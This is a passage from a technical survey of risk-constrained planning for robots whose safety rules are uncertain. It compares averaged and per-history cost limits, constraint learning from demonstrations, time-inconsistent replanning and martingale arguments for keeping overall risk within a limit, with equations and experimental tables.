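Ho and colleagues' remedy is to apply the limit at every history, meaning every sequence of actions and observations that the plan could produce. At each one, the expected cost so far plus the expected cost to come must be within the limit L:

W_t + γ^t F_t ≤ L

W_t is the discounted expected cost of the actions already taken, F_t is the expected cost of the rest of the plan given the current belief, and γ is the discount factor. The agent can keep track of this with an allowance d, which starts at the limit and falls with each action:

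d_0 = L

d_{t+1} = (d_t − expected cost of the action at step t)/γ

The condition then becomes F_t ≤ d_t. Dividing by γ converts the remaining allowance to the next step's units, because later costs are discounted. Since costs are never negative, a plan meets the condition everywhere if and only if its allowance never falls below zero.

Without discounting, the rover starts with an allowance of 5. After a good reading, tunnel A uses up 2 and leaves 3. After a bad reading, tunnel A would use up 8, so the rover has to take tunnel B. In the tape example, each violation has a cost of 1 and L = 0.05. Crossing after tape would use up 0.1, so the robot turns back.

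The dynamic risk limits that Chow and Pavone use can rise on one branch as long as they fall on another. The allowance, however, depends only on what the agent has done and believed along its own path, so the rover can't make up for exceeding it after a bad reading by staying below it after a good one.

The belief and the allowance together make up an augmented state, and planning works backwards over it:

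V(b, d) = max over a of { reward of a + γ E[ V(b′, d′) ] }

Here b′ and d′ are the next belief and allowance, and the agent may take only actions after which it can still stay within its allowance at every later belief. Ho and colleagues prove that this recursion satisfies Bellman's principle. An agent that stores its allowance can therefore solve the problem again at any point without losing any of its plan's expected reward.

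They also prove that if any plan meets the limit everywhere, one of the best such plans involves no coin tosses. Once the agent has tossed a coin and acted on the result, it is at a new history, where the limit applies again. Each action the toss could select must therefore be acceptable by itself, so the agent can just take the most rewarding one.

Each action reduces the allowance by the cost the agent expected when it acted, which may differ from the actual cost. Suppose the rover gets a good reading, enters tunnel A and hits rocks. The damage is 10, but the allowance has gone down by only 2, so the rover could still take on a further expected cost of 3. If the actual damage were deducted instead, the rover could never enter a tunnel that might contain rocks, because one hit exceeds the whole limit.

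When a robot has a posterior over constraints, new evidence changes the expected cost of future actions but not the cost already charged for past ones. Suppose the limit is 0.05 and the robot crosses a strip that has a 4% chance of being off limits, which adds 0.04 to its total. If it then learns that the strip was off limits, the charge for the first crossing stays at 0.04, but another crossing would add 1. If it learns nothing, another crossing would add a further 0.04 and exceed the limit. The probability of at least one violation would still be only 4%, because the strip is off limits for both crossings or neither. An allowance of this kind limits the expected number of violations, so it is stricter than a chance constraint when the same rule comes up repeatedly.

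### Searching for a plan

Beliefs and allowances can take infinitely many values, so a planner can't compute the recursion for all of them. Ho and colleagues' algorithm, ARCS, builds a tree of possible histories instead. It first computes a fallback policy that minimizes expected cost, and uses it wherever the tree ends. Each node of the tree stores a belief, an allowance, upper and lower bounds on reward and cost, and the number of further steps for which the plan is guaranteed to stay within its allowance.

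The algorithm then repeats three steps. It extends the tree, half the time towards promising histories and half at random. It updates the bounds backwards from the new nodes, choosing the most rewarding action whose cost is sure to fit the allowance. Finally, it removes the nodes where even the lowest possible cost is too high. It stops when the whole plan is sure to stay within its allowance forever and the bounds on reward are close enough.

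If ARCS stops, its plan meets the limit everywhere and is as close to optimal as the user asked. But ARCS may never stop, even if a suitable plan exists. One reason is its strict test for the end nodes of the tree. It accepts an end node only if the fallback policy incurs no cost from there, or if the allowance would cover the policy's highest one-step cost at every step forever. With a highest cost of 1 and γ = 0.95, an allowance of 5 covers only five steps, and covering every step takes an allowance of 20. Even a fallback policy that usually incurs no cost and occasionally incurs a cost of 1 would need an allowance of 20.

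### What the experiments found

Ho and colleagues compared ARCS with CGCP, an existing planner for constrained POMDPs. They ran CGCP both with a single plan that the agent followed throughout and with a new plan before every action, based on an updated belief and allowance. A violation here means the allowance fell below zero at some point in the run, whether or not the agent did any damage.

The counterexample is the simplified cave, with readings that are right 85% of the time. In Tunnels, the three routes give rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0.5 and have an 80%, 40% and 0% chance of rocks, respectively. In RockSample, a rover with a noisy sensor decides which rocks on a grid to sample. The numbers after "RockSample" give the grid size and the number of rocks. In Tiger, there is a tiger behind one of two doors, and the agent can listen, for a penalty of 1, before it opens one.

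| Problem (limit) | Violations, planned once | Reward | Violations, replanned | Reward | Violations, ARCS | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample (5) | 0.51 | 12.00 | 0.00 | 6.12 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Tunnels (1) | 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.31 | 1.22 | 0.00 | 1.03 |
| RockSample(4,4) (1) | 0.51 | 10.43 | 0.78 | 1.68 | 0.00 | 6.52 |
| RockSample(5,7) (1) | 0.41 | 11.98 | 0.18 | 9.64 | 0.00 | 11.77 |
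| RockSample(7,8) (1) | 0.36 | 10.78 | 0.20 | 11.17 | 0.00 | 6.61 |
| Tiger (3) | 0.75 | −1.69 | 0.14 | −2.98 | 0.00 | −5.75 |

The plans made once met the averaged limit on every problem, with a mean cost below it or within sampling error of it, even though between 36% and 75% of runs went over their allowance. In Tunnels, the agent following such a plan took the most rewarding tunnel 51% of the time even after observing rocks in it, while with ARCS it never took that tunnel.

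Ho and colleagues write that replanning lowered the violation rate, though not to zero. In their table, however, the rate fell to zero in the counterexample and rose from 0.51 to 0.78 in RockSample(4,4). It also rose from 0.67 to 0.76 in a version of Tiger with a limit of 1.5, although that difference is small enough to be noise.

They don't explain the rise in RockSample(4,4). One possible cause is that each new plan has to meet the remaining allowance only on average over what comes next, so each round of replanning can accept another gamble. The overruns were probably small. If 78% of runs each went over a limit of 1, the mean cost should be at least 0.78, but the table gives 0.72. Sampling error over 100 runs could account for that gap, but a mean this low leaves little room for large overruns. The fall in reward from 10.43 to 1.68 was more serious.

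In the counterexample, replanning earned about half of the predicted 12, because about half of the readings led the rover to give up tunnel A. ARCS took the bypass for a guaranteed 10. It also earned more than replanning in the two smaller RockSample problems, but less in Tunnels, Tiger and RockSample(7,8).

### What the stricter limit costs

ARCS earned 17% less reward than planning once in the counterexample, 36% less in Tunnels, and 37%, 2% and 39% less in the three RockSample problems. Only the 17% loss is clearly due to the stricter limit, because the counterexample is small enough to solve by hand. In the larger problems, part of the loss may come from the search. When Ho and colleagues raised the limit to 1,000, which removed any restriction, ARCS still reached a reward of only 14.9 in RockSample(5,7) after 300 seconds, while a leading planner for problems without limits reached 23.9.

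The averaged limit can also be defended as exactly what the designer specified. Ho and colleagues accept that the rover's behaviour is mathematically correct and attribute it to how the problem is formulated, not to a fault in the planners. If an operator sends 1,000 rovers into different caves, about 400 will hit rocks after a bad reading and 100 after a good one, for a total damage of 5,000, as budgeted. If the rovers took tunnel B after every bad reading, the damage would be only 1,000, but the operator would have given up reward to stay 4,000 under budget.

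Chong and colleagues defend the averaged limit on similar grounds. They ask why a policy should have to be optimal for the same problem at every later state, when the agent has already used part of the limit. But their advice to limit only what a decision can still affect is a reason against the averaged limit, because after a bad reading the rover can no longer affect what it would have done after a good one.

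This defence, like the case for static limits in general, is strongest for a large fleet in independent caves. For a single rover, or for a rule that every robot shares, the low cost after a good reading does not offset the damage after a bad one.

Applying the limit at every belief also turns an average of 5 into a ceiling of 5, so a designer who makes this change should choose the number again. In the cave, any ceiling from 2 to just under 8 gives the same behaviour, and a ceiling of 8 restores the original plan.

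A ceiling can also be impossible to meet. Suppose the robot might see tape only when it is already halfway across the strip, when going on and backing out each carry a 10% chance of violation. With a limit of 5%, the robot can't plan to enter the strip, however unlikely the tape is. If it has to start on the strip, no plan meets the limit, and the rule doesn't determine what the robot should do. ARCS then takes the action with the lowest expected cost, which seems sensible, but the designer can no longer say that the limit holds. Whether a plan meets the ceiling also depends on what the agent observes. A rover that entered tunnel A without taking a reading would have an expected cost of exactly 5, which is within the limit.

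### Later versions of the idea

The averaged limit is still in common use. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) evaluates reward and cost from the start of the episode, as earlier work did. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* keeps this limit but changes the search. Planners of this kind usually give cost the same weight throughout the tree of histories, which the paper shows can lead to short-sighted choices. It gives each history its own weight and reports safer outcomes on two large problems.

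JPL (2025), the NASA laboratory that supported Ho and colleagues' work, lists an extension to reachability objectives, in which the agent must reach a goal. Ho and colleagues suggest applying their method to probabilities and risk measures, since their limit is still on an expected cost. *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (2026) imposes a CVaR limit again at every step, using the latest posterior. Its multi-step result assumes that the controller meets the limit each time. Ho and colleagues' agent checks this in advance by ruling out plans that could leave it with no acceptable option.

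*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) requires that, after every history, the expected cost of the rest of the episode be within a bound that depends on the current state, regardless of the cost already incurred. This rule and Ho and colleagues' rule can give different results for long episodes. Suppose an agent incurs a cost of 2.5 at each step and then has an even chance of stopping, with no discounting. Its expected remaining cost is 5 at the start of every step, so it always satisfies a bound of 5, even on a run where it has already incurred a cost of 50. Ho and colleagues' allowance would run out after two steps.

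Gan and Mandal's rule also allows the robot to decide by coin toss again. At the tape, a robot that crosses with probability 0.5 has a 5% chance of violation before the toss, which is within a bound of 5%. If the result is to cross, its chance of violation rises to 10%. Ho and colleagues' rule wouldn't allow it to cross, because crossing would use 0.1 of an allowance of 0.05.

An agent may need to remember its past to do well under Gan and Mandal's rule, even though the bound depends only on the current state. In their example, two starting states lead to the same third state, where one action earns 1 and costs 1. The bound is 0 from the first starting state and 1 from the second. An agent without memory has to avoid the action and earns nothing, while one that remembers where it started can take the action half the time. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even a roughly optimal policy without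 memory is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method for large problems.

Policies with memory are easier to find. For each state, the planner keeps a set of the pairs of expected reward and expected cost that might be achievable from there. It starts with every conceivable pair, then repeatedly removes those that exceed the state's bound or that no mix of actions and remaining next-state pairs could produce, until there are none left to remove. The agent then chooses the pair with the highest expected reward at the start as its target and replaces it with a new one after each step, so it only needs to remember the current target.

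For a fixed discount factor, rounding the pairs to a grid keeps the running time polynomial in the size of the problem but introduces small errors in reward and in meeting the bounds. Gan and Mandal report a run with four states and five actions that finished after 37 rounds. Their guarantee assumes a finite number of states that the agent can see, so it doesn't carry over directly to an agent whose state includes a constraint posterior.

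## Replanning with the latest posterior

A robot can check its limit at every future belief only if it knows in advance which beliefs it might reach. Under the fifth view, the robot doesn't need to know this. Whenever evidence arrives, it updates its constraint posterior and plans again from where it is, as if the task had just begun. The naive robot did this when it turned back at the tape. Engineers still have some good reasons to build robots this way.

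One reason to replan with the latest posterior is that old evidence shouldn't bind a robot that now knows more. Osogami and Morimura (2015), in *When the optimal policy is independent of the initial state*, imagine two agents in the same state, one partway through a task and the other just starting. Under many risk measures, the two would act differently although they face the same future, as in Gagne and Dayan's grid. If a hospital sent a second robot to take over at the tape, nobody would ask it to use the odds from before the tape came into view.

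Computing a plan that accounts for every future belief is also very hard. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) discusses a simplified problem in which an agent crosses a network of paths and must try a path to find out whether it is blocked. Finding the best policy even for this problem is NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient method for large networks.

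Often no plan is safe under every constraint the robot still considers possible, so a designer can't always take the more cautious approach of requiring one. Chou and colleagues give the example of a robot arm in a cluttered home, where the demonstrations reveal only a few of the many obstacles and the space that is certain to be safe may be tiny or split into disconnected pieces. Their system accepts some risk, acts, and replans as it learns. It is relevant here because the robot learns its constraints from demonstrations and its belief about them changes during the task.

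### From demonstrations to a belief

The system assumes that each demonstration is approximately *locally optimal*, meaning that no small change would lower its cost without breaking a constraint. If someone trying to take the shortest path detours around an empty patch of floor, something must be stopping them from crossing it.

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard test for local optimality, make this precise. Let ξ be the demonstration, c its cost, and g(ξ, θ) ≤ 0 a candidate constraint with parameters θ. There must be a multiplier λ ≥ 0 such that

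g(ξ, θ) ≤ 0

λ g(ξ, θ) = 0

∇c(ξ) + λ∇g(ξ, θ) + terms for the known constraints = 0

The first line requires the demonstration to obey the candidate constraint. The second allows the constraint to affect the path only where the path touches the constraint's boundary. The third requires the constraints to block every small change that would have lowered the cost. If no multipliers satisfy all three lines, the learner rules the candidate out. In the hospital, if the porters' shortest route never came near the strip, λ = 0 works whether or not the strip is off limits, so the demonstrations rule out neither possibility.

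Many candidates usually pass the test. For example, a demonstration that runs along the bottom of an obstacle can determine its left, right and lower sides but not its height. Chou and colleagues describe the forbidden region as a union of boxes, so θ lists the positions of their sides. Their algorithm finds the largest box of θ values that all pass the test, sets it aside, and repeats until no passing values are left. They prove that for such constraints the search ends in finite time and finds every candidate that passes.

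The system treats a demonstration as equally likely under every candidate that passes. Bayes' rule then simply removes the other candidates and rescales the prior:

b(θ) = p(θ) / (total prior probability of the surviving candidates)

The main experiments use a uniform prior, so the probability of any set of candidates is its share of the surviving volume.

### Planning, sensing and planning again

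The robot next looks for an *open-loop* plan, a fixed sequence of movements that doesn't respond to observations. The plan should have the lowest cost among those that are safe with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε plays the role of δ.

To calculate that probability, the planner chooses a path and a set of non-overlapping boxes of θ values. The path must be safe for every value in the boxes, and the boxes must fill at least 1 − ε of the surviving volume. The path may also be safe for some values outside the boxes, so the calculated probability is a lower bound on the true probability of safety.

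As the robot moves, its sensors provide evidence about the constraint. A bump sensor can show that a particular point is forbidden, and a laser scan can classify thousands of points at once. A torque sensor on an arm may show only that some part of the arm has touched something. In each case, the robot removes the candidate constraints that don't fit the evidence, rescales the probabilities of the rest, and solves the planning problem again. It switches plans if the old one is now unsafe or no longer the best.

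The robot can sometimes prepare these switches in advance, because it can learn that it needs to switch only at points on its path that might be unsafe. This requires that the model includes every obstacle, the sensors have a limited set of possible readings, and the planner stops after a certain number of switches. But the planner picks the main path before it works out the contingencies, so that choice doesn't account for what the robot will learn on the way.

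### What the safety guarantee covers

The guarantee covers one open-loop plan under one belief. A robot that follows the plan to the end has at most an ε chance of violating the constraint, provided that the demonstrations were locally optimal, the true constraint is among the candidates, and the prior is right. Chou and colleagues do not prove a similar bound for the whole episode, in which the robot may use several plans.

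Even the guarantee for one plan applies only when the planner can use the box method. For more complicated robots or constraints, the system samples a finite number of constraints from the belief and plans against those. The result depends on the sample, so there is no guarantee.

The replanning robot also has no fixed ε. If its task is to minimise violations, it looks for the smallest ε that at least one plan can meet. If its task is to minimise cost, it minimises the plan's cost divided by its probability of being safe. So when no plan meets the limit a designer had in mind, the robot still takes the safest plan it can find, or the one with the lowest ratio, however risky. The method sets no level of risk at which the robot should stop and ask for help.

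### Results on an arm and two quadrotor tasks

Chou and colleagues tested the system in simulation. Lower figures are better, and the figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Task and measure | Belief-based replanning | Cautious or less informed method | Optimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor with payload, violations | 0.54 ± 0.94 | 1.30 ± 1.36 | 9.10 ± 4.65 |
| Quadrotor in a maze, control cost | 1.28 ± 0.27 | 6.29 | 5.51 ± 1.65 |
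| Arm at a shelf, joint movement in radians | 8.19 | 18.24 | 143.31 |

In the first task, a quadrotor carried a load of unknown weight past an obstacle of uncertain size. Its one demonstration showed that a squared control effort of 97.85 was safe, and the true limit could be anywhere from there to 100. Each plan had only 30 time steps, and no path could satisfy every possible constraint in that time. The quadrotor's first plan was to fly over all the possible obstacles and risk exceeding the control limit.

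That plan was safe for 69.10% of the possible constraints, so the robot set out with a 31% chance of a violation. After each violation, it updated its belief and switched plans. The next four plans were safe for 54.90%, 56.33%, 73.91% and 98.00% of the constraints that were still possible. Based on these figures, 69% of runs should have no violations, 17% should have one, 8% two and 6% more, which closely matches the results of 500,000 simulated trials. Each percentage assumes that all the earlier plans failed, so none of them limits the risk of the whole task.

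The competing method with 1.30 violations drew possible constraints at random and planned to satisfy as many of them as it could without making the problem infeasible. The optimistic method avoided only the places known to be forbidden.

In the maze, five demonstrations revealed five obstacles but little about their size, which left 30 uncertain parameters. The quadrotor could see two metres ahead. Chou and colleagues required that it be able to see any doubtful spot from earlier on its path and brake before reaching it. Under the simplified flight model used for planning, a wrong guess therefore led to a detour rather than a collision. A path that was safe for every possible constraint existed in this case, but the quantity the planner minimises was about five times as large for that path.

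After two demonstrations, the arm had to move from below a shelf to above it, and it hit a box that wasn't in its model. No single box-shaped obstacle could explain both the demonstrations and the collision, so the system added a second, which raised the number of parameters from 6 to 12. It then planned a wider path and reached the goal. The rival that needed 18.24 radians had neither the demonstrations nor the box model, so it bumped into the shelf several times before locating it.

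This is the strongest evidence for replanning in the three tests. The arm's original belief assigned that collision zero probability, so even a perfect plan over all its future beliefs would not have specified what to do next.

The quadrotor results provide less evidence about replanning itself. The optimistic methods also replanned, so the system's advantage over them comes from its better use of the belief. The experiments did not include a planner that had the same belief and either kept to its first plan or anticipated what it would learn. The true constraints in both quadrotor tasks also came from the robot's own belief, so that belief was correct by construction.

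Replanning can also be slow. In the payload task, computing the belief took 3.3 seconds and planning took 1.1 seconds. For the arm, planning took 5 to 20 minutes, and updating the belief after a single contact could take 30 minutes.

### Later work on inferred constraints

Boxes approximate many real obstacles poorly. Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021), in *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, replace them with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose values at any set of points are jointly Gaussian. The KKT conditions show where a demonstration touches the constraint's boundary and which way the boundary faces there, and the Gaussian process uses this information to estimate the constraint elsewhere. For a tree-shaped obstacle, its mean estimate wrongly marked about 0.6% of states as safe, compared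 with 14.9% for an earlier method limited to six boxes.

The planner calculates the joint probability that all the points on a path are safe, and keeps the path only if this is at least 1 − δ, which was 0.9 in the tests. The guarantee again covers one plan and assumes that the true constraint is a random draw from the process. The robot doesn't sense the constraint or replan on the way.

Some more recent systems also learn constraints before the task starts. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) updates a Gaussian-process posterior by requesting new demonstrations between start and goal points chosen to reduce uncertainty. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) learns distance and orientation limits from video and plans with a single estimate of each. Its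 safety margins allow for errors in predicting movement, but not for uncertainty about the limits. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) trains one neural network to represent the constraint, using only safe demonstrations and a learned model of how the robot moves.

In *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty*, the controller updates its beliefs during the task and imposes its CVaR limit again at every step. In *Belief-Overlap Partial Inversion* (2026), a humanoid robot also updates its beliefs while pushing a cart, estimating the cart's mass and whether its rear wheels are constrained. The robot replans five times a second but avoids unnecessary changes to the path it is already following. The wheel constraint is a physical fact about the cart, though,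 rather than a safety rule inferred from people's behaviour.

### A traveller who is certain to lose time

In an example from Osogami and Morimura, an agent that replans does worse whatever happens, so replanning can't be defended by saying that the agent no longer cares about the risk measure used at the start. That defense was possible in the earlier examples, where the robot did worse only on average or by that measure.

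A traveller has to get from A to C through one of two junctions, B or B′. Traffic is normal with probability 0.8 and busy otherwise. Like an unknown rule, it is fixed from the start, and the traveller finds out which it is on reaching B or B′. Driving from A to either junction takes 10 minutes, and driving from B′ to B takes 5. Driving from B to C takes 50 minutes in normal traffic and 110 in busy traffic. Driving straight from B′ to C takes 60 minutes in normal traffic. In busy traffic, it takes 70 minutes with probability 0.8 and 150 with probability 0.2.

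| Plan | Minutes, normal | Minutes, busy | Mean | Variance | CVaR, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B–C | 60 | 120 | 72.0 | 576 | 120 |
| A–B′–C | 70 | 80 or 160 | 75.2 | 313 | 96 |
| A–B′–B–C | 65 | 125 | 77.0 | 576 | 125 |
| A–B′, then via B only if normal | 65 | 80 or 160 | 71.2 | 359 | 96 |
| A–B′, then via B only if busy | 70 | 125 | 81.0 | 484 | 125 |

Suppose the traveller wants the lowest mean time with a variance of at most 360. The best plan is to drive to B′, then go through B if traffic is normal and straight to C if it is busy.

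If traffic is normal, a traveller who replans at B′ goes through B as intended. If it is busy, the remaining time on the direct road has a variance of 1,024, which is over the limit, so the traveller also goes through B. (The paper prints 1,124, but this doesn't affect the result.) The replanning traveller therefore never goes straight from B′ to C, though that option was the only reason to drive to B′. The traveller always takes A–B′–B–C, which is five minutes longer than A–B–C in either kind of traffic.

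Minimising CVaR with α = 0.2 gives the same result. Two plans tie for the best score at the start, and both go to B′. Once there, the traveller prefers to go through B whether traffic is normal (55 minutes, against 60 on the direct road) or busy (a CVaR of 115, against 150 on the direct road).

### Conditions that prevent the change of plan

Osogami and Morimura prove that an optimal plan stays optimal if the objective and the limit each meet a condition. The condition on the objective is close to the one that Shapiro and Pichler need when plans tie. If one plan will be at least as good as another whatever the agent learns next, and might be better, the objective must already score it higher today. The condition on the limit is that a plan that meets it now must still meet it later. If either condition fails, the agent's optimal plan will change in some problem, though the agent won't necessarily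 lose as badly as the traveller.

The mean, entropic risk and expected utilities in general meet the condition on objectives. Nested CVaR fails it because of ties, but a nested measure that mixes in some of the mean at every stage meets it. The traffic example has no tie, and nested CVaR correctly ranks the route through B, which scores 120, ahead of the route through B′, which scores 125.

A cap on the highest possible cost meets the condition on limits, but an ordinary chance constraint or variance limit doesn't. Osogami and Morimura's general fix is to impose the limit again at every state the agent might reach, much as in the fourth view. This removes the inconsistency from their example, but at a limit of 360 it also leaves the traveller with no permitted plan, because the only two plans within the limit at the start both use the direct road from B′ in busy traffic. With a limit of 576,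 the traveller could take A–B–C.

Of the two versions of Chou and colleagues' system, the one that minimises the probability of violation meets the condition on objectives, because that probability is an expected value. The one that minimises the ratio of cost to safety does not. Suppose that finding tape in the hospital corridor raises to 50% the chance that the strip is off limits, and that only delays count as costs. At the start, planning to creep across if there is tape scores 0.4/0.95 = 0.42, and planning to turn back scores 0.7. Once the robot finds tape, creeping across scores 4/0.5 = 8 and turning back scores 7, so it switches to turning back.

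Passing isn't enough to make open-loop replanning optimal, because the result assumes that plans can respond to what the agent learns. A traveller who compared only fixed routes by their mean time would choose A–B–C at 72 minutes and miss the adaptive plan, which averages 71.2.

Osogami and Morimura don't measure how often plans change in real tasks or how much the changes worsen the outcome. Their example weakens the argument that an agent that knows more shouldn't be bound by old evidence, since the traveller's original plan already specified what to do in busy traffic. The arm that hit an unmodelled box had no such instructions, so it had to replan.

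## Whether replanning uses up the original safety margin

A robot can keep every new plan within its risk limit δ and still exceed that limit over the whole journey. Whether replanning uses up the safety margin depends on how much risk the robot allows each new plan and on what "safety margin" means. People use the term for the limit δ itself, for the unused risk (δ minus the risk of the current plan), and for the physical buffer (the distance a robot keeps from where it thinks a forbidden area begins). For example, the hospital robot's plan X has a 1% chance of violation, so with δ = 0.05, 4 percentage points of risk are unused.

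### A buffer that shrinks as the robot learns

Suppose a robot must stop short of a boundary that it has inferred from demonstrations. Its posterior for the boundary's position is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. To keep the chance of crossing at 5%, it must stop 1.645σ before the expected position. If σ is 1 m, this buffer is 1.65 m. If a sensor reading then reduces σ to 0.4 m, the buffer shrinks to 0.66 m.

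The risk is still 5%, even though someone watching the robot might think it had used up most of its margin. The buffer was there to cover the robot's uncertainty, which has since decreased.

The reading also moves the expected position of the boundary. A robot that always stops 0.66 m before the new expected position has a 5% risk of crossing after every reading, and therefore a 5% risk overall. But if the robot moves its stopping point forward when the 5% limit allows it, and does not move it back when the limit requires an earlier stop, the overall risk rises to about 9%. This is because about 14% of readings require an earlier stop, and after those the chance of crossing is 34% on average. The overall risk exceeds 5% even though the first plan and every new plan met that limit.

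### What evidence does to the risk of a fixed plan

The extra risk comes from a simple piece of accounting. Let V be 1 if a plan leads to a violation at any point in the journey and 0 if it does not. The plan's risk at time t is the average of V given the evidence so far:

R_t = E[V | evidence up to t]

If the robot sticks to the plan, then

E[R_{t+1} | evidence up to t] = R_t

because the average of the later averages is the average now. A quantity with this property is a *martingale*. In the tape example, plan X's risk of 0.01 becomes 0.1 after tape and 0 otherwise, so its average doesn't change. Evidence can move the risk of a fixed plan a long way in either direction, but it can't change the average, provided the robot's probabilities are right. A fixed plan can include responses to evidence, as long as the robot decided on them in advance.

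A plan that uses its whole risk limit must therefore exceed that limit after some possible evidence, unless no evidence could change the robot's estimate of its risk. If some evidence can lower the risk below 10%, other evidence must be able to raise it above 10%. So a conditional risk above δ is no sign that the original calculation was wrong.

### Five ways to respond to news

Suppose δ = 0.10 and the robot's plan has a risk of 0.10. Before the robot has taken any of that risk, it will get either good news, which lowers the plan's risk to 0.02, or bad news, which raises it to 0.18. The two are equally likely.

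| Rule | Risk after good news | Risk after bad news | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the plan | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Replan up to 0.10 after good news, keep the old plan after bad news | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Cap the risk at 0.10 after either | at most 0.10 | at most 0.10 | at most 0.10 |
| Recondition | at most 0.02 | at most 0.18 | at most 0.10 |
| Recondition, and also cap the risk at 0.10 | at most 0.02 | at most 0.10 | at most 0.06 |

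Only the second rule breaks the limit. The robot needed the risk of 0.02 after good news to balance the 0.18 after bad news, so it could not take more risk after good news and stay within the limit. If every piece of good news is followed by another chance of the same kind, the overall risk rises to 0.16 after two rounds and 0.17 after three, and it approaches 0.18.

Few designers would choose this rule on purpose, but they can easily end up with it. A designer may set a cap of 0.10 after either kind of news, and the robot may find after bad news that no available plan meets it. If the software then falls back on the old plan, the robot is following the second rule. The hospital robot could do the same with δ = 0.05. Suppose it takes a shortcut with a 5% risk when it sees no tape, and when it sees tape, it is too late to turn back. Its overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.055,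 which exceeds δ.

Under reconditioning, a new plan must be no riskier, given what the robot now knows, than the plan it replaces. The robot can still replan to save time or energy, but it can't take on extra risk to do so after good news. After bad news, it may accept a risk of 0.18 even if a plan with a risk of 0.10 is available. The last rule in the table prevents this wherever a safer plan exists, and if there isn't one, the overall risk is still at most 0.10. However, that rule gives up some performance, since the robot may use little more than half of the risk it was allowed.

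A strict version of reconditioning also discards any allowed risk that the first plan left unused. To avoid this, the robot can add the unused part to each later limit, as Chow and Pavone's formula does.

### A fresh limit at every step

The cap of 0.10 worked in the table because the robot had taken no risk before the news arrived. If a robot has already taken some risk, resetting the limit can let its total risk exceed the original limit. Suppose the limit for a journey is 10%. A robot takes a 5% risk in the first half, comes through safely, and then plans the second half with a new limit of 10%. Its overall risk can reach 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5%.

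With N steps and a fresh δ at each one, the robot has at least a 1 − δ chance of getting through each step safely, so the overall risk can be as high as

1 − (1 − δ)^N

If each of N = 10 successive plans has an independent δ = 0.05 chance of violating a constraint, the chance of at least one violation is 40%. Chou and colleagues' planner can have this problem because its ε covers only one plan at a time. Ho and colleagues' allowance prevents it.

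The formula assumes that the robot immediately finds out whether it has broken the rule, but a robot that is unsure of its constraints may not. Suppose the limit is a 5% risk per step, and exactly one of twenty strips of floor is off limits. If the robot crosses ten different strips without feedback, each crossing carries a 5% risk and the overall risk is 50%. With feedback, it would have to stop after the first safe crossing, because the next strip would have a 1/19 (5.3%) chance of being off limits. If it crosses the same strip ten times and learns nothing, the overall risk is only 5%. The same limit per step can therefore allow an overall risk of anywhere from 5% to 50% over ten steps, depending on how the rules are related and what the robot learns.

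### Why reconditioning keeps the original limit

Let r_k be the risk of the plan that the robot adopts at step k, given the evidence so far, and let q_{k+1} be the risk of the same plan after the next piece of evidence. Then

E[q_{k+1} | evidence up to k] = r_k

r_{k+1} ≤ q_{k+1}

The first line is the martingale property and the second is the reconditioning rule. Together they give

E[r_{k+1} | evidence up to k] ≤ r_k

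This makes the risk a *supermartingale*, a quantity that never rises on average. The average of the final risks is the overall probability of violation, so that probability can't be higher than the first plan's risk, which was at most δ. The robot also always has a permitted plan, because the old plan always passes the test.

The proof depends on a probability being an average, so it doesn't work for CVaR. Suppose the hospital robot must keep its static CVaR (α = 0.1) at or below 6, which allows plan X. At the tape, Y has the lower conditional CVaR, so a robot that reconditions on CVaR may switch to Y. Its CVaR as judged from the start is then 7, which breaks the original limit even though the switch made the remaining journey look safer.

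The robot can avoid this by storing the threshold u, as a precommitted robot does, and reconditioning on the expected overshoot above it. With u = 4, the expected overshoot after tape is 1.6 for X and 3 for Y, so the robot may not switch. Reconditioning also works for entropic risk and nested CVaR, because both evaluate risk consistently.

### Controllers that replan at every step

Most of the research on this accounting comes from *model predictive control*, which engineers use for systems such as heating in buildings. The controller predicts the next several steps and works out the best sequence of actions. It carries out only the first action, measures the result and starts again. The stochastic version allows for random disturbances, such as changes in the weather, and uses chance constraints. The constraint itself, such as a minimum room temperature, is known.

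Engineers want such a controller to have *recursive feasibility*, meaning that if the first planning problem has a solution, every later one does too. This is hard to guarantee with Gaussian disturbances because they have no maximum size, and a large enough disturbance can leave the system in a state from which no plan meets the limit.

Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback*, solve this by judging the limit from the start of the run. They split the system's state into a planned part and an error, the difference between the actual and planned states. A fixed correction rule acts on the error, so the error's distribution doesn't depend on the plan. The designer can therefore work out in advance how wide a buffer the error needs, and the planned part must stay at least that far inside the constraint.

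At each step, the new plan starts from the state the previous plan predicted, even if the measured state differs. The measurement affects only the objective the controller minimises. If the first problem has a solution, the rest of the previous plan is available at every later step, and the limit holds for the whole run as judged from the start.

Hewing and colleagues tested this on a simulated vehicle whose speed had to stay within 3 units with at least 80% probability at each step. The buffer was 1.53, so the planned speed could be at most 1.47. They compared it with direct feedback, which starts from the measurement if the problem then has a solution and from the old prediction otherwise. They repeated the test with an actuator a fifth as strong as the controllers assumed. Each violation rate is the highest at any step, measured over 1,000 runs.

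| Controller | Violations, correct model | Cost | Violations, weak actuator | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect feedback | 8.0% | 7.76 | 19.8% | 91.22 |
| Direct feedback | 6.9% | 7.71 | 11.0% | 145.68 |
| Indirect feedback with a penalty for predicted violations | not tested | not tested | 11.3% | 116.87 |

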